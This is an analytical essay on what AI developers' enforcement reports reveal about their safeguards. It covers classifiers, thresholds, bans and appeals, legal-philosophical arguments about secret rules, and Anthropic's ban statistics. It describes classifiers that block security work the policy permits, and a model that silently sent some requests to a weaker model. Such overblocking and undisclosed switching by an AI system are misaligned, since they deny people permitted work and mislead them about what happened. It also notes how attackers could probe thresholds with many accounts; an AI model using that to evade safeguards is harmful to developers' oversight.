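# What AI Developers' Enforcement Reports Show About Their Safeguards

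## What developers publish about their safeguards and what they withhold

An enforcement report is a published account of how an AI developer applied its rules to its users. The developer may give the number of accounts it banned, describe a misuse operation it broke up, or state how well its screening software performs. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published such reports since 2024, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, since 2025.

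A developer's published policy sets out what users may do, including whether they may write ransomware, and how its models should behave. The developer generally does not publish the operational rules that decide particular cases, such as how suspicious a message has to seem before software blocks it, or how many blocked messages lead to a user losing the account.

### The layers of protection

Developers use several layers of safeguards, so if a request gets past one, another may still stop it. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) gives a brief official description of these layers in an overview from February 2026, which accompanies figures required by EU law. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives a fuller description that includes the human investigators, whom the overview leaves out.

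The first safeguard is the usage policy. Anthropic publishes its rules, but often not the test that decides whether a given user has broken one. It revises its Usage Policy about once a year, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), dated 8 October, introduced a version that takes effect on 12 November. Much of the revision reorganizes existing rules. For instance, rules against fake accounts and fabricated news sites used to sit in separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, and now share one section on deceptive campaigns. The new version also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude, while still allowing ordinary frustration, criticism and dark fiction. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) pointed out that the company has given no comprehensive definition of abuse, and it is unclear how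 many cruel messages count as "sustained". This matters little here, because the main sanction is that Claude ends the conversation, but such ambiguity matters more when the sanction is a ban.

Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a public document of principles, and human trainers review the model's answers and reinforce the better ones. The company also tests each new model against the Usage Policy before release and reports the results in a system card, a long safety document that accompanies the model. Outsiders can read the principles and the test results, but not the graded answers used in training. The effects of training are also barely visible in Anthropic's regular enforcement figures, which cover banned accounts, appeals, child-safety reports and government requests for data, but not the harmful requests Claude declines.

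Classifiers are models that label a request or an answer as violating a rule or not, and they run while the main model answers. Anthropic's are versions of Claude with special instructions or extra training, and several can run at once, each looking for one type of harm. When a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can give Claude additional instructions to steer its reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained its classifiers for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons content on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and that they screen both what users send and what the model writes back.

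A classifier of this kind typically produces a score, and the developer sets a threshold, the score at which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more innocent requests. Thresholds are the clearest example of an operational rule, and developers seldom publish anything about them.

One partial exception dates from the summer of 2026, when Anthropic put its model Claude Fable 5 back into service and explained how its cybersecurity classifiers sort requests. There are four categories, each with a list of examples:

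- prohibited use, such as developing malware or evading antivirus software
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses) and writing exploits
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
- benign use, such as debugging, installing patches and reading logs

Anthropic intends to block everything in the first category and, until it can better tell who is asking, the second. It also blocks "a large fraction" of the third and occasionally some of the fourth, because it sets a "safety margin" that only lets a request through if it looks very clearly safe. The company disclosed that the margin for Fable 5 is larger than for earlier models, without giving its size. Readers can therefore tell that the errors lean toward blocking too much, but not how many there are.

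Sometimes a developer does not tell users that a safeguard has acted. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune that Fable 5, at its release in June, silently handed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page system card, and researchers who found the passage objected. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and the company promised the day after the release to make every such switch visible.

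Matching uploads against known abuse images is much simpler. Software computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, from each uploaded image and compares it with databases of hashes from known child sexual abuse material. The rule is almost fully public, since an image either matches an entry or does not, and only the database is withheld. New images have no entry to match, so developers need classifiers to detect them, and the threshold for flagging an image is again unpublished. According to OpenAI's EU report for 2024, the system temporarily removes an image that the classifier flags, a human moderator reviews it, and OpenAI reports illegal material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. At Anthropic, hash matches accounted for about five in six child-safety reports in the first half of 2026. Anthropic and its search provider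 also block web addresses that lead to illegal content.

Human investigators look for what automated screening misses, mainly patterns that no single message reveals. For example, forty accounts that ask for variations on the same social media post may be an influence operation, even though each request is unremarkable on its own. To find such cases, Anthropic uses a model to summarise individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble across the account. Its investigators also compare an account's activity with typical usage, check their own data against outside reports of threats, and read hacker forums. *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's page about this team, lists six steps in the work: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Anthropic does not publish its detection signals, the particular signs that mark an account as suspect, such as how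 large a spike in activity prompts an investigation.

The last step is to warn, suspend or ban the account. Anthropic's help page lists reasons for a ban, including repeated violations of the Usage Policy, breaches of the terms of service, and creating an account from an unsupported location, which need not involve a harmful request. OpenAI's automated system tracks each account's violations, sends warnings, and may end access after repeated misuse. Human agents typically review the individual violations that could lead to termination. Neither company publishes how many violations it takes to lose access.

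### One request, from prompt to ban

Unpublished details can determine whether a safeguard blocks a legitimate request. Suppose an analyst at a small company finds a strange program on a colleague's laptop and asks Claude to work out what it does. Reverse engineering malware is a standard defensive task, and Anthropic's list for Fable 5 classes it as benign use. Claude's training gives it no obvious reason to refuse. Yet Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page updated in October, warns that the company's classifiers may interrupt "malware analysis" on its generally available models. The two statements can both be true because the list describes what the classifiers are for, while whether this message gets through depends on the safety margin, whose size only Anthropic knows.

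Suppose the analyst learns that the program used a trick to hide from the company's antivirus software. She asks for a harmless test file that uses the same trick, so that she can check whether the new settings catch it. The classifier blocks her request because Anthropic prohibits help with antivirus evasion, even though it acknowledges that defenders do this regularly.

Our analyst probably doesn't learn much from the block. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a blog post by Helton, reproduces a real block message from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The message attributed the block to "violative cyber content", linked to the Usage Policy and offered a form for security professionals who want fewer blocks. It did not identify the words or the purpose that had set off the classifier. The form might not help her either, because Anthropic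 explained in an earlier version of the help page that approval could lift blocks on high-risk dual use but not on prohibited use.

The analyst rewords the request and tries again four times. An honest user who thinks the software has misunderstood her would do this, and so would an attacker looking for a gap in the safeguards. Under an account-level rule, it now matters whether five attempts at one question count as five violations or one, and whether a blocked request counts at all, since it produced nothing. Anthropic warns businesses that build on its models through its API according to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior" across the whole account, but does not state the thresholds. If the analyst exceeds the threshold that applies to her, she gets a warning and may later be banned. She can appeal, and the Safeguards team, which handles misuse, can review the case again. If she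 is banned and appeals, the next set of figures will include her as one banned account, one appeal and, if the team agrees with her, one overturn, which is a ban reversed on appeal.

The published policy was the same at every step. She would have kept her account if the margin had been slightly narrower or the permitted number of violations slightly higher, but nobody could have detected either change by reading the policy.

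### Three kinds of report

Developers' most regular enforcement reports are sets of counts. For example, Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, along with the number of appeals and overturned bans.

A threat-intelligence report is a developer's account of particular misuse operations that it found and stopped. In a report of 8 October 2026, OpenAI described accounts from Russia that had used ChatGPT to run a fake think-tank aimed at Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved. Case studies tend to describe in detail what the operators did but give few numbers.

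The remaining kind gives error rates or other performance figures for classifiers. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI states that a new version of its moderation model did 42% better on an internal test, "measured by 'area under precision recall curve'". Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are violations, and recall is the share of real violations that the classifier catches. Moving the threshold for flagging a request usually improves one at the expense of the other, and the area under the curve summarizes how well a classifier does on both across all thresholds. A 42% gain on that measure is evidence of a better classifier, but it doesn't show how many violations the classifier misses at the threshold OpenAI uses.

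Developers published case studies first. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), published on 14 February, named five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia whose accounts the company had closed after working with Microsoft. OpenAI promised to keep the public informed about such groups "when warranted", so it chooses which cases to disclose. It had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's transparency figures lists the company's threat reports back to March 2025, and Anthropic published another in September 2026.

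Regular enforcement counts began a year after OpenAI published its first case studies. On 27 February 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages, with what it called its "first periodic report" on bans, appeals and overturns. The report covers July to December 2024, and Anthropic has since added figures for each half-year. Performance figures have no comparable schedule and tend to appear in other documents, as OpenAI's did in its EU report.

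Some of what the companies publish serves purposes other than letting outsiders check their rules. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which looks back on two years of threat reports, gives its purpose as helping the industry and wider society "identify and avoid such threats". A good case study can do that without revealing anything about how the developer decides whom to ban. Anthropic has a broader aim for its hub, which is to show the public that it is building "AI systems worthy of trust". That is closer to a claim about the safeguards themselves and harder to support with totals.

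### Why developers withhold the operational rules

Developers withhold details of how they detect misuse mainly for security, because people who know a threshold can stay under it. If five flagged messages led to a ban, a malicious user could stop at four and open a new account. If investigators looked for sudden bursts of activity, an influence operation could spread the same work over more accounts and more days. A detection signal is often useful only because the people it catches do not know about it, and publishing it would help them far more than it would help honest users.

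Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, the prompting tricks that get a model past its safeguards, reflects the same thinking. The company treats widespread knowledge of a jailbreak as part of the danger, and one factor it scores is how easily an attacker could get hold of the trick. A public jailbreak receives the full score on this factor, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can receive zero.

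This is a good argument for hiding what triggers a ban, but a weaker one for hiding everything that bears on a decision. Anthropic's own conduct suggests as much. It published the four cyber categories with dozens of examples, presumably because it judged that attackers would gain little from them, and it dropped the silent downgrades within a day of releasing the model. How much secrecy security justifies is open to dispute, but developers will keep some operational rules secret under any plausible arrangement, and outsiders can judge those rules only by their results. Bans could rise because abuse increased, or because the developer lowered a threshold and started catching more people like the analyst. This raises the question of what outsiders can learn about the safeguards from results alone.

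## What makes a rule public, and whether reporting its results is enough

The analyst whose request the classifier blocked can read Anthropic's full Usage Policy and look up how many accounts the company has banned, but she can't find out how close she is to a ban herself. Whether Anthropic owes her that information depends on what makes a rule public. Publicity is the requirement that the people subject to a rule, and the wider public, can know the rule and the reasons for it. Philosophers have disagreed for more than two centuries about how much it demands.

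### Kant, Rawls and Fuller

In an appendix to his essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for actions that affect other people's rights. Such an action is wrong if publicly announcing the principle behind it, which Kant calls its maxim, would defeat the action's purpose or turn everyone against it. One of his examples is a state that promises to aid an ally but considers itself free to break the promise whenever its own survival is at stake. If it said so openly, other states would avoid the alliance.

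Kant's publicity test can show that a maxim is unjust, but not that it is just. As he observes, someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide their plans.

A harder problem is how specific the maxim has to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) illustrates this with a police raid on a local mafia. The police can't announce the day of the raid, since the mafiosi would hide, but they can announce that they raid criminals without warning. Adding the date to the maxim doesn't make the raid unjust. Similarly, a developer would defeat the rule "We ban an account at the fifth flagged message" by publishing it, but could publish "We ban repeat offenders at a threshold we keep secret, so that nobody can stay just under it." Kant doesn't tell us which version to test, so a developer that chooses the wording will nearly always pass.

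In *The Publicity Principle* (1996), the legal philosopher David Luban proposes a correction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses. If publishing a plan would frustrate it, he treats that as a sign of injustice only when the frustration rests at least partly on good moral grounds. A ransomware writer who stays under a published threshold has no such grounds, but the researchers who objected when they learned that Fable 5 silently sent some of their requests to a weaker model had a reasonable complaint.

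In *Political Liberalism*, first published in 1993, the American philosopher John Rawls (2005) asked that the principles governing a society's basic institutions actually be public. He distinguished three levels of publicity. At the first, citizens accept the principles, know that others accept them too, and have good reason to believe that their institutions satisfy them. At the second, citizens also share the general beliefs that support the principles, such as beliefs about how people and institutions behave. At the third, the full justification is available to anyone who wants to study it, even if most people never do.

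Rawls also thought that principles of justice should give people clear directions, and that others should be able to verify whether people comply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this second requirement most plausibly concerns people in aggregate. For example, we can tell whether a town's residents mostly refrain from littering without knowing whether any particular resident litters. This part of Rawls's view most favors enforcement statistics, which also describe a population without identifying anyone.

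In *The Morality of Law*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1964) imagines an inept king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, which the blog post *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists. Rex can fail to make his rules available to the people who must follow them, write rules that nobody understands, change them so often that nobody can plan around them, or announce one thing and administer another. Fuller calls the requirement that official action match declared rules "congruence", and he treats it separately from promulgation, the duty to publish. The separation is useful because a government could publish an excellent code and ignore it, or faithfully apply a code that nobody outside the government had read.

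Officials also create expectations where no announced rule applies. According to a passage from the revised edition, which DBx (2021) reproduced on the blog Cafe Hayek, governments should respect the expectations that their past treatment of such situations has justified. A security researcher whose questions about malware have gone unblocked for a year has such an expectation. If a retrained classifier starts blocking the same questions, she loses something she reasonably relied on, even if the text of the policy hasn't changed.

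All of this theory was written for states, and an AI developer is a company. Rawls was describing a political relationship that we "enter only by birth and exit only by death", whereas the analyst can cancel her subscription and try a competitor. He also excluded associations such as churches and universities from public reason, the kind of reasoning that officials owe to citizens. So a developer that falls short of these standards hasn't wronged anyone in the way a government would have. But it does write rules, decide who has broken them and take away a tool that people may need for their work, and the comparison to a government gets stronger as the tool becomes harder to replace.

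### Four things a developer can disclose

An organization that enforces rules can disclose four separate things:

- **The text of the rule.** Anthropic publishes its ban on developing malware, but not the score at which a classifier treats a message as an attempt to do so.
- **The reasons for the rule.** Anthropic has explained that it blocks penetration testing on Fable 5 because it can't yet tell well enough who is asking.
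- **The record of its application.** Counts of bans, case studies and classifier error rates all belong here.
- **The fact that something is secret, and why.** A developer can acknowledge that it uses a threshold it won't publish, and explain its decision.

If a developer publishes a rule without the reasons for it, people can obey the rule but will find it hard to argue with. *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) explains that government agencies give public reasons so that the people affected can assess a rule, and that doing so can also deter abuses of authority. The reasons for a general rule differ from the explanation a banned user gets for her own ban, which developers handle separately.

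Some philosophers have defended withholding the last item on the list. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that secrecy could make an otherwise wrong action right, and that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He worried that ordinary people would misuse the permission. If they learned that lying was sometimes acceptable, they would lie too often. A developer that followed Sidgwick would hide both its thresholds and the fact that it had any. The large developers mostly acknowledge that thresholds exist, so their users can object to that even without knowing the numbers.

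Enforcement reports supply the record of application and sometimes part of the fourth item. Readers of Anthropic's disclosure about Fable 5's safety margin, for instance, learned that a secret setting existed and which way it had moved.

### The argument that results are enough

Someone who thinks that a published policy and regular enforcement reports satisfy publicity can argue as follows:

1. A rule is public when the people it binds can find out what it requires of them.
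2. Developers publish their usage policies, so users can find out what those policies require.
3. Developers keep secret only how they detect violations, and a method of detection doesn't require anything of anybody.
4. Enforcement reports show that developers apply the policies they published.
5. Therefore users know the rules, the public can see that the rules are in force, and publicity demands nothing more.

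The argument has considerable merit. A speed limit is still public even if the police don't announce where they will park. Making an organization account for itself is also useful, even if its audience can't check every detail. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill thought that merely having to account for one's conduct was a strong inducement to act in ways one could decently account for. A company that must publish its overturned bans every six months has a reason to avoid bans that would be embarrassing to overturn.

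The first premise leaves out the reasons for a rule, but a developer could easily add those, so the omission doesn't matter much. The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because a company could ban 11.4 million accounts in half a year, as Anthropic did, either by enforcing its policy scrupulously or by banning many people for things the policy allows. The total shows that the company is enforcing something, but not that it is enforcing the published policy, which is what Fuller's congruence requires. The littering example doesn't help here, because residents know what litter looks like and can check the street themselves, while readers of an enforcement report can't see the conversations.

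But the argument depends mostly on its third premise, that only detection is secret. A 1984 article about criminal law is useful for examining that premise.

### Rules for users and rules for enforcers

Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, took up Jeremy Bentham's distinction between rules addressed to everyone, such as "Let no man steal," and rules addressed to judges, such as "Let the judge cause whoever is convicted of stealing to be hanged." Dan-Cohen calls the first kind conduct rules and the second decision rules. He argues that the two match only if there is a good reason for them to, though people usually assume they must match because judges just "apply" the law.

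To show why they might not, he imagines a world in which the public and the officials live in separate soundproof rooms, and each group hears only the rules addressed to it. He calls this acoustic separation. Suppose someone commits a crime because another person has threatened him. Excusing him is fair, since the judge might have given in to the same pressure. But people who know about the excuse may give in more easily, or may hope to use it. Acoustic separation solves this problem, because the public hears only "do not commit crimes" while the judges hear "do not punish those who acted under duress". Dan-Cohen thinks real societies have partial separation, since some legal messages reach officials much more reliably than they reach the public.

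A published policy is a set of conduct rules, while operational rules are mostly decision rules. Some operational rules closely resemble the duress defense. Anthropic's policy forbids even one attempt to write ransomware, but if the company bans an account only after several violations, its decision rule is more lenient than its conduct rule. Publishing the number would tell users how many violations they could commit before being banned. A user who isn't punished for a first violation has no reason to complain, and Dan-Cohen likewise observes that criminals don't protest when officials are more lenient than the public rule.

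The safety margin on Fable 5, by contrast, makes the decision rule stricter than the conduct rule, because it can block the analyst's request for help with a task that Anthropic itself classes as benign. This harms someone who read the policy and relied on it. Dan-Cohen accepts that such expectations are often reason enough to keep the two kinds of rule consistent, and his defense of leniency does not justify a developer's stricter decision rule.

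So the third premise is true of only some secrets. A developer can hide how many violations lead to a ban without misleading anyone about what is allowed, at least if each counted violation really is one. But a classifier that blocks requests the policy permits changes what users can do, and calling it "detection" hides this.

In a footnote about his imaginary world, Dan-Cohen raises the possibility that the public could guess the hidden decision rules by watching patterns of outcomes. This might work in a courtroom, where spectators hear what the defendant did and then see what happens to him. Enforcement totals don't allow it because they leave out what the banned users did. An attacker with fifty accounts is best placed to guess a classifier's threshold, since he can vary a request slightly each time and record which versions get through. Publishing totals while keeping the rules secret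 can therefore leave the honest public knowing less about the rules than the people they are meant to stop.

Dan-Cohen concludes that hidden decision rules are compatible with the rule of law, but that this is not enough to make them legitimate.

### Secrecy that can be defended in public

*Democratic Secrecy*, by the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999), starts from a conflict: some policies that citizens want can't work unless officials keep parts of them secret, but citizens can't hold officials to account for things they can't see. Thompson argues that officials may keep a policy secret if the decision to do so is itself public, so that citizens can debate whether the secrecy is justified and end it if it isn't. This is the fourth kind of disclosure on the list above. Developers could reasonably argue on this basis that they may keep the threshold secret as long as they publicly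 defend doing so.

A practice from freedom-of-information law shows what such a defense needs. An American agency sometimes gives what lawyers call a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists because either answer would reveal the secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a principle permitting such responses could pass Kant's test if the public has discussed which grounds for refusal are legitimate and "procedural checks are in place". Developers do reasonably well on the first condition, since the security case for hiding detection signals is easy to state and most people would accept it. They do less well on the second, because if the analyst appeals her ban, a team at the company that banned her reviews the case.

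Luban gives another reason not to accept secrecy just because it could be defended in principle. He thinks the best way to get officials to make policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that the policies will become public. If only the developer knows an operational rule, only the developer can judge whether the rule would survive exposure, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it would. Anthropic's silent downgrades are a small example. The company presumably thought it could defend them when it released the model, but it changed its mind after outsiders noticed. Luban also criticizes the usual excuse that leaders know best, pointing out that they would have to know better than the public, which depends on how they became leaders. Developers probably know better than the public which signals attackers exploit, but it's much less clear that they know better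 how many innocent security researchers it is acceptable to block.

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz has a different objection to secret law. He argues that citizens share in what their state does, and that a state that hides its law keeps them from knowing what they are party to. This doesn't fully apply to a company, because users don't make its policies in the way citizens are supposed to make their laws. But it explains why a company owes publicity to more people than those it might punish. Someone who has never opened a ChatGPT account still has an interest in what OpenAI lets other people do with ChatGPT.

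*Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) describes such law as an entrenched feature of American national security, where secret rules and secret legal interpretations have governed surveillance, terrorist watch lists and targeted killings. One of those surveillance programs is a good test of the argument that reporting results is enough, because the government published results throughout. Tax audits are a useful comparison, since the government also combines secrecy with statistics there.

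### Tax audits and telephone records

The Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, can audit only a small share of the returns it receives. It scores returns with a secret formula to help choose which to examine. People who knew the formula would write their returns to suit it, so federal law allows the agency to withhold its selection standards where disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. The tax code, regulations and long instructions are public, and the agency publishes audit rates every year.

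Few people regard this as secret law, because the public tax code, not the formula, determines how much a taxpayer owes. A high score leads to an audit, in which an examiner compares the return with that code. If the taxpayer disagrees with the result, she can go to court and argue about the same code. She already understands what an audit is for, so published audit rates add to what she knows by showing how likely one is.

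The formula could still cause harm by selecting one group of taxpayers for audit far more often than another, and audit rates sorted by income wouldn't reveal it. That selection would be unfair, but the law under which people were audited would still be public.

The telephone records case began with section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in 2001. Section 215 let the government ask a special surveillance court for orders to obtain business records relevant to an investigation, such as one into terrorism. The statute was public, and every year the Justice Department told Congress in a public letter how many applications it had made. For 2012 it reported 212. The court modified 200 of them and denied none.

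Since 2006 the court had accepted a secret interpretation of the word "relevant" in the statute, under which practically every American's telephone records were relevant because investigators might need to search all of them to find a connection to terrorism. An order could therefore require a telephone company to hand over details of all its customers' calls daily. A reader who took the statute at face value couldn't have known this, and would have imagined some two hundred investigations, each with a request for records about particular suspects. The court renewed the program roughly every ninety days, so about four of the 212 applications in 2012 would have been enough to keep it going, and shutting it down that January would barely have changed the published total.

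Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned in 2011 that the government was relying on a secret reading of the law, but secrecy rules prevented them from explaining it. The public found out in June 2013, when newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. In a January 2014 report, a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that section 215 did not authorize the program and recommended ending it. Two of the five members disagreed about the law.

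The program's defenders reply that judges approved each order and members of Congress could receive classified briefings, so the interpretation wasn't hidden from everyone who might have checked it. These were real safeguards, of a kind that AI developers mostly lack, but they didn't help the public interpret the yearly count. Someone who had only the statute and the number 212 was worse off than someone with the statute alone, because the number made a misleading picture more precise.

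| What can be disclosed | Tax audits | Telephone records before June 2013 | AI developers' safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the rule | Tax law public, selection formula secret | Statute public, decisive interpretation secret | Policy public, criteria and thresholds mostly secret |
| Reasons | Public for the tax law | Secret for the interpretation | Public for some rules |
| Record of application | Yearly audit rates | Yearly count of applications | Bans, appeals, case studies, some performance figures |
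| Fact of secrecy and its justification | Public | Secret, apart from the senators' hints | Public in general terms |

Enforcement reports can supplement a public rule, but they can't replace publishing it, because readers can't interpret a count without knowing the rule. "We audited one return in two hundred" is informative because anyone can find out what auditors look for. People learned very little from "the court approved 212 applications" because they didn't know what an application could cover.

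To tell the two situations apart, it helps to ask whether changing the organization's secret would change what people are allowed to do or only their chance of getting caught. A new audit formula changes who gets inspected but not how much tax anyone owes. A new interpretation of "relevant" changes what the government may collect.

Developers keep both kinds of secret. The signs that lead an investigator to look at a cluster of accounts are like the audit formula, as long as someone then judges those accounts against the published policy. OpenAI typically has human agents review violations that could end a user's access, so its bans are closer to the tax case if the reviewers apply the published policy. When a classifier blocks a message outright, nobody then checks the message against the policy, so the classifier's threshold decides the outcome. In that respect it is closer to section 215,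 though the consequences for any one user are far smaller.

### Vague words with unpublished definitions

The word "relevant" was public, but its interpretation was secret. The same could be true of words in usage policies, such as "sustained" in Anthropic's new rule against cruelty towards Claude. Any system that enforces the rule has to apply some threshold for what counts as sustained, and users won't find that threshold in the policy.

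Sometimes the unpublished definition only helps software find cases that any reader would recognize. Anyone can tell that a program which encrypts a hospital's files and demands payment is ransomware, so a secret test for spotting requests to write one is like the tax example. But where sensible readers would disagree about whether the word applies, the secret definition determines what the rule forbids. The rule is then like section 215, and users can't learn what they may do from published bans, however many there are.

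*Government in Ignorance of the Law*, an old Harvard Law Review article, made a similar point about administrative regulations, the detailed rules that agencies write to carry out statutes. It argued that citizens needed to know about the regulations as much as the statutes, because the regulations also had the force of law. The article opened by remarking that no tyrant had ever been cruel enough to punish people for disobeying orders he had kept from them. An operational definition relates to a usage policy much as a regulation relates to a statute.

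A developer can reply that people cope with vague rules all the time. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose objections to Rawls are discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave the example of wartime Britain, where everyone was expected to "do his bit". Nobody could have said how much sacrifice that required, but people could make an honest effort to meet the expectation, so it would be absurd to reject it for being vague. Most Claude users can likewise tell that they shouldn't torment it for hours.

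The usual response to Cohen is that vagueness is tolerable when a rule's burden on people is small compared with the good it does, and less tolerable as that burden grows. By that standard, vagueness is acceptable in the cruelty rule, which carries a mild sanction, but not in a rule about security research that can lead to a ban. Honestly trying to comply doesn't protect the analyst if she can't tell which of her ordinary tasks will count against her.

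A better reply from developers is that there may be no definition to publish. A classifier learns its standard from examples and stores it in an enormous set of numbers. If developers published those numbers, ordinary readers would learn nothing from them, and attackers could practice evading a copy of the classifier. Even a written definition might do harm if it showed people exactly how to describe a forbidden project so that it fell just outside the definition.

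This is a good reason not to publish the classifier, but users mainly need to know what the rule means in difficult cases. Courts have long explained vague words through published decisions, and developers can do something similar with examples, as Anthropic did for its four cybersecurity categories. Developers can leave out harmful requests that narrowly get through, since attackers would learn most from those. Harmless requests that the classifier wrongly blocked are much safer to publish, since they mostly show attackers what doesn't work, and they are the examples the analyst needs. Anthropic's help-page warning about malware analysis is a small step in this direction.

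## Counts of banned accounts, appeals and reinstatements

As of late November, the newest half-yearly figures on Anthropic's Transparency Hub were dated 23 July 2026 and covered January to June. The counts below are Anthropic's own, and each percentage is one count divided by another.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
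| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. The first half of 2026 accounts for 78% of all the bans in the table.

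A year earlier the number of bans had dropped by 37%, while Claude's business was growing quickly. According to CNA's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, the number of accounts on course to bring in more than $100,000 a year grew nearly sevenfold in the year to September 2025. Big business customers are not typical users, but the drop suggests that the number of bans is not a reliable measure of how much people use Claude, or misuse it.

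The number of banned accounts can also differ from the number of banned people, because one user may have several accounts and a spammer may have thousands. The hub doesn't define a ban clearly enough to show whether a temporary suspension counts, or whether an account that the company bans, reinstates and bans again counts once or twice.

### Why bans rose nearly eightfold

At least six developments could have raised the total: more users, more abuse, more automated sign-ups, better detection, stricter rules, and tighter enforcement of the limits on where people may use Claude. They combine roughly like this:

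*bans = N × v × c + M*

N is the number of accounts, v is the share of them that break a rule, and c is the share of those that Anthropic catches and bans. M is the number of accounts it bans by mistake. Anthropic publishes the total number of banned accounts but none of these four quantities.

The same number of bans can result from different rates of rule-breaking, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Claude had 50 million accounts in late 2025, 10% of them broke a rule, and Anthropic caught 29% of those. Ignoring mistaken bans, it would have banned 1.45 million accounts. If all three quantities then roughly doubled, the new total would be 11.4 million (100 million × 20% × 57%). The total would also be 11.4 million if the number of accounts rose to 200 million and the share breaking a rule stayed at 10% (200 million × 10% × 57%).

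Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of accounts, so outsiders can't calculate what share of them it bans. The company must have a good idea of this number and could publish it now. Calculating what share of rule-breaking accounts it catches would require the total number of those accounts, which is hard even for Anthropic to find out because it includes the ones the company missed.

Claude gained users. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026) reports that paid subscriptions more than doubled in the first months of 2026, according to an analysis of card payments by about 28 million American consumers. The analysis leaves out free accounts and accounts outside the United States, which may have grown faster or slower. If the total number of accounts only doubled, the other developments would still have to explain a fourfold increase.

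In one very large abuse case, publicized in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reported. The accounts had produced over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 650 each on average. Even if Anthropic banned all of them within the half-year, they would make up only about 0.2% of the total bans, since each adds one to the count, the same as a banned account that never sent a message.

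Automated sign-ups could account for much larger numbers. Someone who resells access to Claude or runs a spam business can write a script that opens thousands of accounts, and can run it again after each wave of bans. The total would then rise because the bans were failing to keep that person out. A filter for such sign-ups would have to act early, and it would sometimes block real people. *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (ASI 启示录, 2026), an alarmed Chinese article about the July figures, repeats an unverified complaint of this kind from a user who says they lost an account 15 minutes after opening it, without having sent anything.

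Appeals rose almost as fast as bans, by a factor of 7.7 compared with 7.9. If scripts had opened most of the additional accounts, few of those bans should have led to an appeal, and appeals should have risen much more slowly than bans. I count this as modest evidence against the idea that scripts explain nearly all of the increase in bans.

 It isn't strong evidence, because people who automate sign-ups can automate appeals too.

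Better detection would raise the total even if users behaved the same way. Anthropic could have retrained a classifier, lowered a threshold or found a new way to link related accounts, most likely without announcing it. A lower threshold would raise both M and c.

### The stated grounds for a ban

The remaining explanations concern the rules. In the editions for late 2024 and early 2025, the only ground Anthropic gave for acting against a user was a violation of its Usage Policy. In the edition for late 2025, it added violations of its consumer and commercial terms of service and of its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use Claude. The total can now include people banned for using Claude in an unsupported country, even if they only wanted help with homework, as well as people banned for requesting ransomware. Anthropic doesn't break down the 11.4 million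 bans by ground, so outsiders can't tell how many resemble either case.

The wider wording may reflect a real change. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic complained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* that firms from restricted countries were still getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. It barred any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the organization operates. But the stricter rule applied to organizations, and CNA put Anthropic's total business customers at just over 300,000. Unless the barred firms had a great many accounts each, they can't explain much of an increase of ten million.

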